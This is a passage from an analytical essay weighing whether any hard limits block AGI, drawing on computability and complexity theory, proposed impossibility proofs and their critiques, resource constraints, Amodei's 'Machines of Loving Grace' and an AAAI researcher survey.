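The count of ten fallen barriers and the perfect record are both illustrative. Commentators tend to remember predictions that failed spectacularly, and they can easily leave out a standing barrier as one that hasn't fallen yet. If three standing barriers were counted against the record, ten out of thirteen would have fallen, and the estimated chance that the next one falls would be 11/15, or 73%. That may be too low, because the three could still fall.

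The rule also assumes that future barriers will resemble past ones, which is doubtful. A barrier is usually recorded because someone built a test for it. If software can check the answers, developers can generate similar problems and train models on them with reinforcement learning. This is why models have improved quickly at mathematics and coding. Training them to choose promising research directions is much harder, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good.

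METR's November update included some tasks of this kind, and the models did badly. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the failures.

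Models may overcome these barriers next, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 also started close to zero. But its games show when a level is complete, while a developer who wanted to train a model to design good evaluations would first need a reliable way to recognize a good evaluation.

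## Limits that are proven or proposed

Every barrier in Amodei's record was a task that models had failed at. Such failures can't show that a barrier is permanent, because the next model may succeed. Showing that requires an argument that covers future models, and mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have offered several. Because Amodei was discussing the path to AGI, refuting him requires showing both that a hard limit exists and that it keeps AI from doing what people can do.

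### Limits on every reasoner

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. If someone claimed to have written such a checker, we could write a second program that runs the checker on its own code. This program would loop forever if the checker predicted that it would stop, and stop if the checker predicted that it would loop, so the checker would be wrong about it. Faster computers don't help, because the proof doesn't depend on speed.

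This result, known as the halting problem, gives people no advantage over machines. A few lines of code can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach asked in 1742 whether such a number exists, and nobody could answer in the following two and a half centuries, so nobody could say whether the program ever stops. People and programs can both settle many individual cases, and Turing ruled out only a program that settles all of them.

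Other problems have solutions that take too long to find. A salesperson planning the shortest round trip through n cities has (n − 1)!/2 routes to choose from. For 20 cities that is about 6 × 10^16 routes, and a computer that checks a billion routes a second would take almost two years to check them all. For 25 cities it would take about ten million years.

Better methods help a great deal. One standard method builds the answer from shorter partial routes and takes roughly n² × 2^n steps. For 20 cities, that is about 400 million steps, which the same computer would finish in less than half a second. For 60 cities, even this method would take more than 100,000 years. Most computer scientists believe that every exact method eventually becomes this slow on some inputs, though nobody had proved it when these methods were invented. Delivery companies use routes that are nearly the shortest, and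 an AI could do the same.

Chaotic systems set a limit on prediction. In such a system, small errors grow exponentially, so a forecast is useful only until the error becomes too large:

- Days of useful forecast = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

Suppose a forecast's error doubles every two days and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 128 times its initial size. That takes seven doublings, or 14 days. Halving the initial error adds two days, and cutting it to a thousandth adds about 20. Forecasting 28 days ahead would require measurements 128 times as accurate. As Amodei notes in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, even an enormous increase in computing power therefore extends a forecast only slightly, and measurement errors may reduce the gain further.

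These are hard limits, so "There's no such thing" is false if Amodei meant it literally. But they also apply to people, who have general intelligence despite them.

### Whether anyone can model human intelligence

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that the limits on prediction keep AI below human level. They say AGI is mathematically impossible because people, and the processes that exhibit intelligence, are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They add that the environments people cope with are open-ended and "non-ergodic", which roughly means that even a very long record of the past may not be a reliable guide to the future.

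Landgrebe and Smith reject two theoretical replies. The first relies on theorems showing that a large enough neural network can approximate a very wide range of mathematical functions. This isn't enough by itself, because proving that a suitable network exists doesn't provide a way to find it. The second is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process, presumably including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith find serious problems with this reply.

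But even if those replies fail, their argument is incomplete, because predicting a system and matching its abilities are different tasks. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. People also can't predict the open-ended world they live in, and they manage by noticing mistakes and adjusting. An AI would need to cope about as well as they do, which doesn't obviously require an accurate model of a human being or of the world's future.

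Landgrebe and Smith also dismiss rising benchmark scores, arguing that test questions leak into training data, some tests are badly built, and developers optimize for them. They have a point, since Epoch AI had to correct FrontierMath and Artificial Analysis had to remove questions it had published. Those faults weaken the evidence for Amodei's claim, but they can't show that AGI is impossible.

### What a transformer can compute

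Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes text through a fixed number of layers, no matter how hard the question is. In each layer, a step called attention lets tokens draw on information from other tokens. The last layer produces the probabilities for the next token.

Suppose a coin is under one of five cups, and a prompt lists 1,000 swaps of the cups. A person would follow the coin from one swap to the next. A model with 80 layers that must answer immediately has to process the whole sequence within those layers, and may fail. If it writes down the coin's position after each swap, it can read that position from the text and has only one more swap to work out. Reasoning models use their written reasoning in this way. With unlimited room to write and no mistakes, a model could follow any step-by-step procedure, as a person can with pencil and paper.

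Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the fixed amount of computation. They found that a small Llama model from Meta performs exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether it asks about renewable energy or for a solution to a quadratic equation. In general, they estimate the computation at N² × d operations, where N is the number of tokens in the prompt and d is how many numbers represent each token.

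Sikka and Sikka's theorem concerns a prompt that contains a task of size n, with n smaller than N. They conclude that the model "will unavoidably hallucinate" if the work needed for the task grows at least as fast as n³. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the schoolbook method is one such task. The proof relies on a 1965 theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, which shows that computers can solve some problems only with more time. Sikka and Sikka add that one AI agent can't reliably check another's work on such tasks, because checking may take just as long.

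By the paper's formula, the limit doesn't affect short prompts when the task takes n³ steps. Since n is smaller than N, the task takes fewer than N³ steps, which can exceed N² × d only if N is larger than d. If d is 3,000, the prompt has to be longer than 3,000 tokens before the task needs more operations than the model performs. Tasks whose number of steps grows faster than n³, such as checking every route between cities, can exceed the limit with much shorter prompts.

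The formula also covers the computation for one token of output, and a model that writes more tokens performs more computation. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this extra computation lets reasoning models overcome the limit, though they call their view intuitive and leave a rigorous analysis for later. Their first reason is that the basic operation stays the same. This is weak, because a computer's processor also has simple basic operations and solves hard problems by performing many of them. Their second reason is that the models can't write nearly enough tokens for many complex tasks. This is a real constraint, but developers can relax it by paying for longer answers.

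A model can also avoid the hallucination without doing the computation itself, by declining the task or by writing and running a short program, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC Prize's games. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one model alone, and mention efforts to combine models with more rigorous tools. Their theorem therefore applies to a language model working alone, not to AI in general.

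The claim about checking is also too broad. Verifying that a route is the shortest can be extremely hard, but adding up its distances is enough to verify that it is under 500 kilometres. Similarly, finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but checking them by multiplication is easy.

People do worse than computers on most of these tasks. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, so a person doing one a second without a break would need about 32 years. A definition of AGI based on human ability can't require a model to do this unaided.

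### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that creating systems with human-like cognition is computationally intractable, which would be much more damaging to Amodei's position. In a press text carried by ScienceBlog, Iris van Rooij called AGI "impossible" and the pursuit of it "a fool's errand". She grants that human-like AI may be possible in principle, but argues that finding it would take an unmanageable amount of computation.

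The proof imagines a developer who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people did in them. From these she has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance:

- Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

Here s is a situation, A(s) is the program's response, B is the set of all possible responses, and B_s is the set of responses that would be human-like in s. If 10 of 1,000 possible responses are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to beat 1% by a small margin, ε. This standard is very low, so if meeting it is intractable, full human-like behaviour must be as well.

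Van Rooij and colleagues argue that learning human-like behaviour is intractable by relating it to a problem that computer scientists already consider too hard to solve efficiently. Someone receives sample inputs, each with an answer of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to determine which. If the developer had an efficient method for learning human-like behaviour, she could apply it to these samples and see whether the resulting program beat chance. That would solve the hard problem efficiently, so the method can't exist.

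Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. The developer's method has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to samples that could follow almost any pattern, including patterns no person would produce. Human behaviour is highly structured. For instance, chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, and the images people respond to have regularities. A method could exploit that structure and still fail on the arbitrary samples.

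Guerzhoy shows the gap by replacing human behaviour with other tasks. The same proof would imply that learning to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection is intractable, although neural networks have learned to do this. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. The proof establishes only that no efficient method can learn every pattern, which researchers have known since the 1980s.

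One way to repair the proof might be to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behaviour must include patterns that are too hard to learn. Guerzhoy replies that human working memory is small, and that people usually write down the intermediate steps of a long calculation. If the training data include those steps, learning may be much easier. A repaired proof would also have to define "human-like" precisely and account for a learning method's built-in assumptions. Some neural networks learn images easily because their design suits images, and a suitable design for learning human behaviour might exist too.

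Guerzhoy claims that nobody has proved AGI unlearnable, without claiming that it is learnable. Existing language models are some evidence against the strong claim, because they predict what people write far better than chance. Written text is only part of human behaviour, but the proof, if it worked, would apply to text too.

### Text, electricity, chips and money

Developers could run out of resources long before they reached a mathematical limit. DeepMind's 2022 results on scaling imply that training text should grow roughly in proportion to model size, so making a model ten times as large takes about 100 times the computation. Doing this twice takes 10,000 times the computation, which at constant prices would raise the cost of a $100 million training run to $1 trillion. Cheaper chips and better methods reduce that figure, but developers can't keep multiplying their spending by 100.

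Human writing is also finite, so developers can't keep adding more of it once they have used all the good text they can get. They can still train models on text that other models have written, or on problems whose answers software can check. *Future of AI Research*, a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), describes recent work on such synthetic data. It also identifies the cost of employing thousands of people to rate models' answers as a major bottleneck.

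Shortages of electricity and chips mostly cause delay, since companies can build more power stations and factories if they have time and money. Progress could stop if investors gave up before the models earned enough to pay for the next round. That would be a commercial failure, and later developers with cheaper chips could try again.

None of these shortages meets the definition of a hard limit, because more resources or better engineering would remove them. But if current methods needed more computing power than the world economy could supply, the difference between a shortage and a hard limit would matter little to anyone relying on those methods. Shortages could therefore undermine the claim that bigger models will be enough more than the claim that AGI is possible by some method.

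The human brain is good evidence for the second claim. It runs on about 20 watts. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million words by age 30, while large language models train on trillions of tokens. The comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently people learn, because they also learn by seeing and touching things, and evolution has shaped their brains in advance. Still, human-level intelligence evidently doesn't require huge amounts of power or text.

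### Amodei's own list of limits

Seven months before Amodei said that hard blocks were nowhere to be seen, he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which names five factors that could limit what intelligence achieves and might appear to be such blocks. He applies to intelligence an idea from economics, that more of one ingredient helps little when another is scarce. An air force with too few planes, for example, gains little by hiring pilots.

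| Factor | Amodei's example | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take time | Laboratory methods that replace live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists can't choose between their theories | A bigger particle accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | The motion of three bodies under gravity | Very little, for long-range prediction |
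| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials | A better trial system |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

To illustrate the first factor, suppose a drug takes ten years to develop: four years of thinking and analysis, and six years of waiting for results from cells, animals and patients. An AI that does the thinking 100 times as fast cuts the total to about six years. Even infinitely fast thinking would save no more than four years, so the project speeds up by a factor of less than 1.7, however intelligent the AI is.

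Amodei expects larger gains because intelligence can also shorten the waiting. He notes that scientists knew about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR gene editing in the 1980s but took another 25 years to repurpose it. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at at least ten times the present rate. One reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thought even this was too cautious and doubted that anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks are unavoidable.

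The essay's five factors limit what an intelligent system can accomplish in the world. The later remark is compatible with them if it was about whether AI can become that intelligent, and the context supports this reading. According to BusinessGhana, Amodei was describing steady progress towards AGI and had just said that "the water is rising everywhere". In a footnote to the essay, he also predicts that AI will continue to get smarter quickly but that other factors will eventually limit its effect.

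In a New York Times interview from February 2026, transcribed in StationLM's *Anthropic's Chief on A.I* (2026), he accepted limits above human level but expected none below it, as he had in his late 2024 interview. He said that "the real world has a lot of limiters" and doubted that a godlike machine would be much better at curing diseases than 100 million AI systems at the level of human geniuses. He thought those systems might arrive within one or two years, or perhaps five. "There's no such thing" was a careless way to put his position, since his own essay calls physical laws absolute.

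### What AI researchers expect

Many researchers disagree with Amodei about current methods. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents to an AAAI survey of 475 people, mostly academics, thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Around 60% of those who answered questions on factual reliability disagreed that the problem would soon be solved.

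The 76% figure concerns scaling, so it counts against the view that bigger models will be enough. A respondent could give that answer and still expect AGI within ten years through a new method. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, as in the hybrid systems that Gary Marcus favours. That is a forecast about which engineering methods will work, so it assumes that at least some of them will. The report's chapter on robots and other embodied AI states that so far "there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles" to human-level performance or beyond.

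The sample also limits what the survey can show. Respondents chose which themes to answer questions on, and only about 55% chose reasoning and 31% embodied AI. People who pick a theme probably care about it more than their colleagues do and may have a favourite approach to defend. Academics may underrate methods that only large companies can afford to test, while Amodei runs a company that needs investors to believe in those methods.

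The answers are also old for a fast-moving field. AAAI's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and its report cites results from December 2024 to support the claim that factuality is "far from solved". At that time, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half of SimpleQA's questions correctly. (The report wrongly attributes the test to Google.) Gemini 3 Pro did much better in February 2026, though it still made many errors. The respondents who expected no quick solution were right, but the results would have looked much the same if the problem were being solved slowly.
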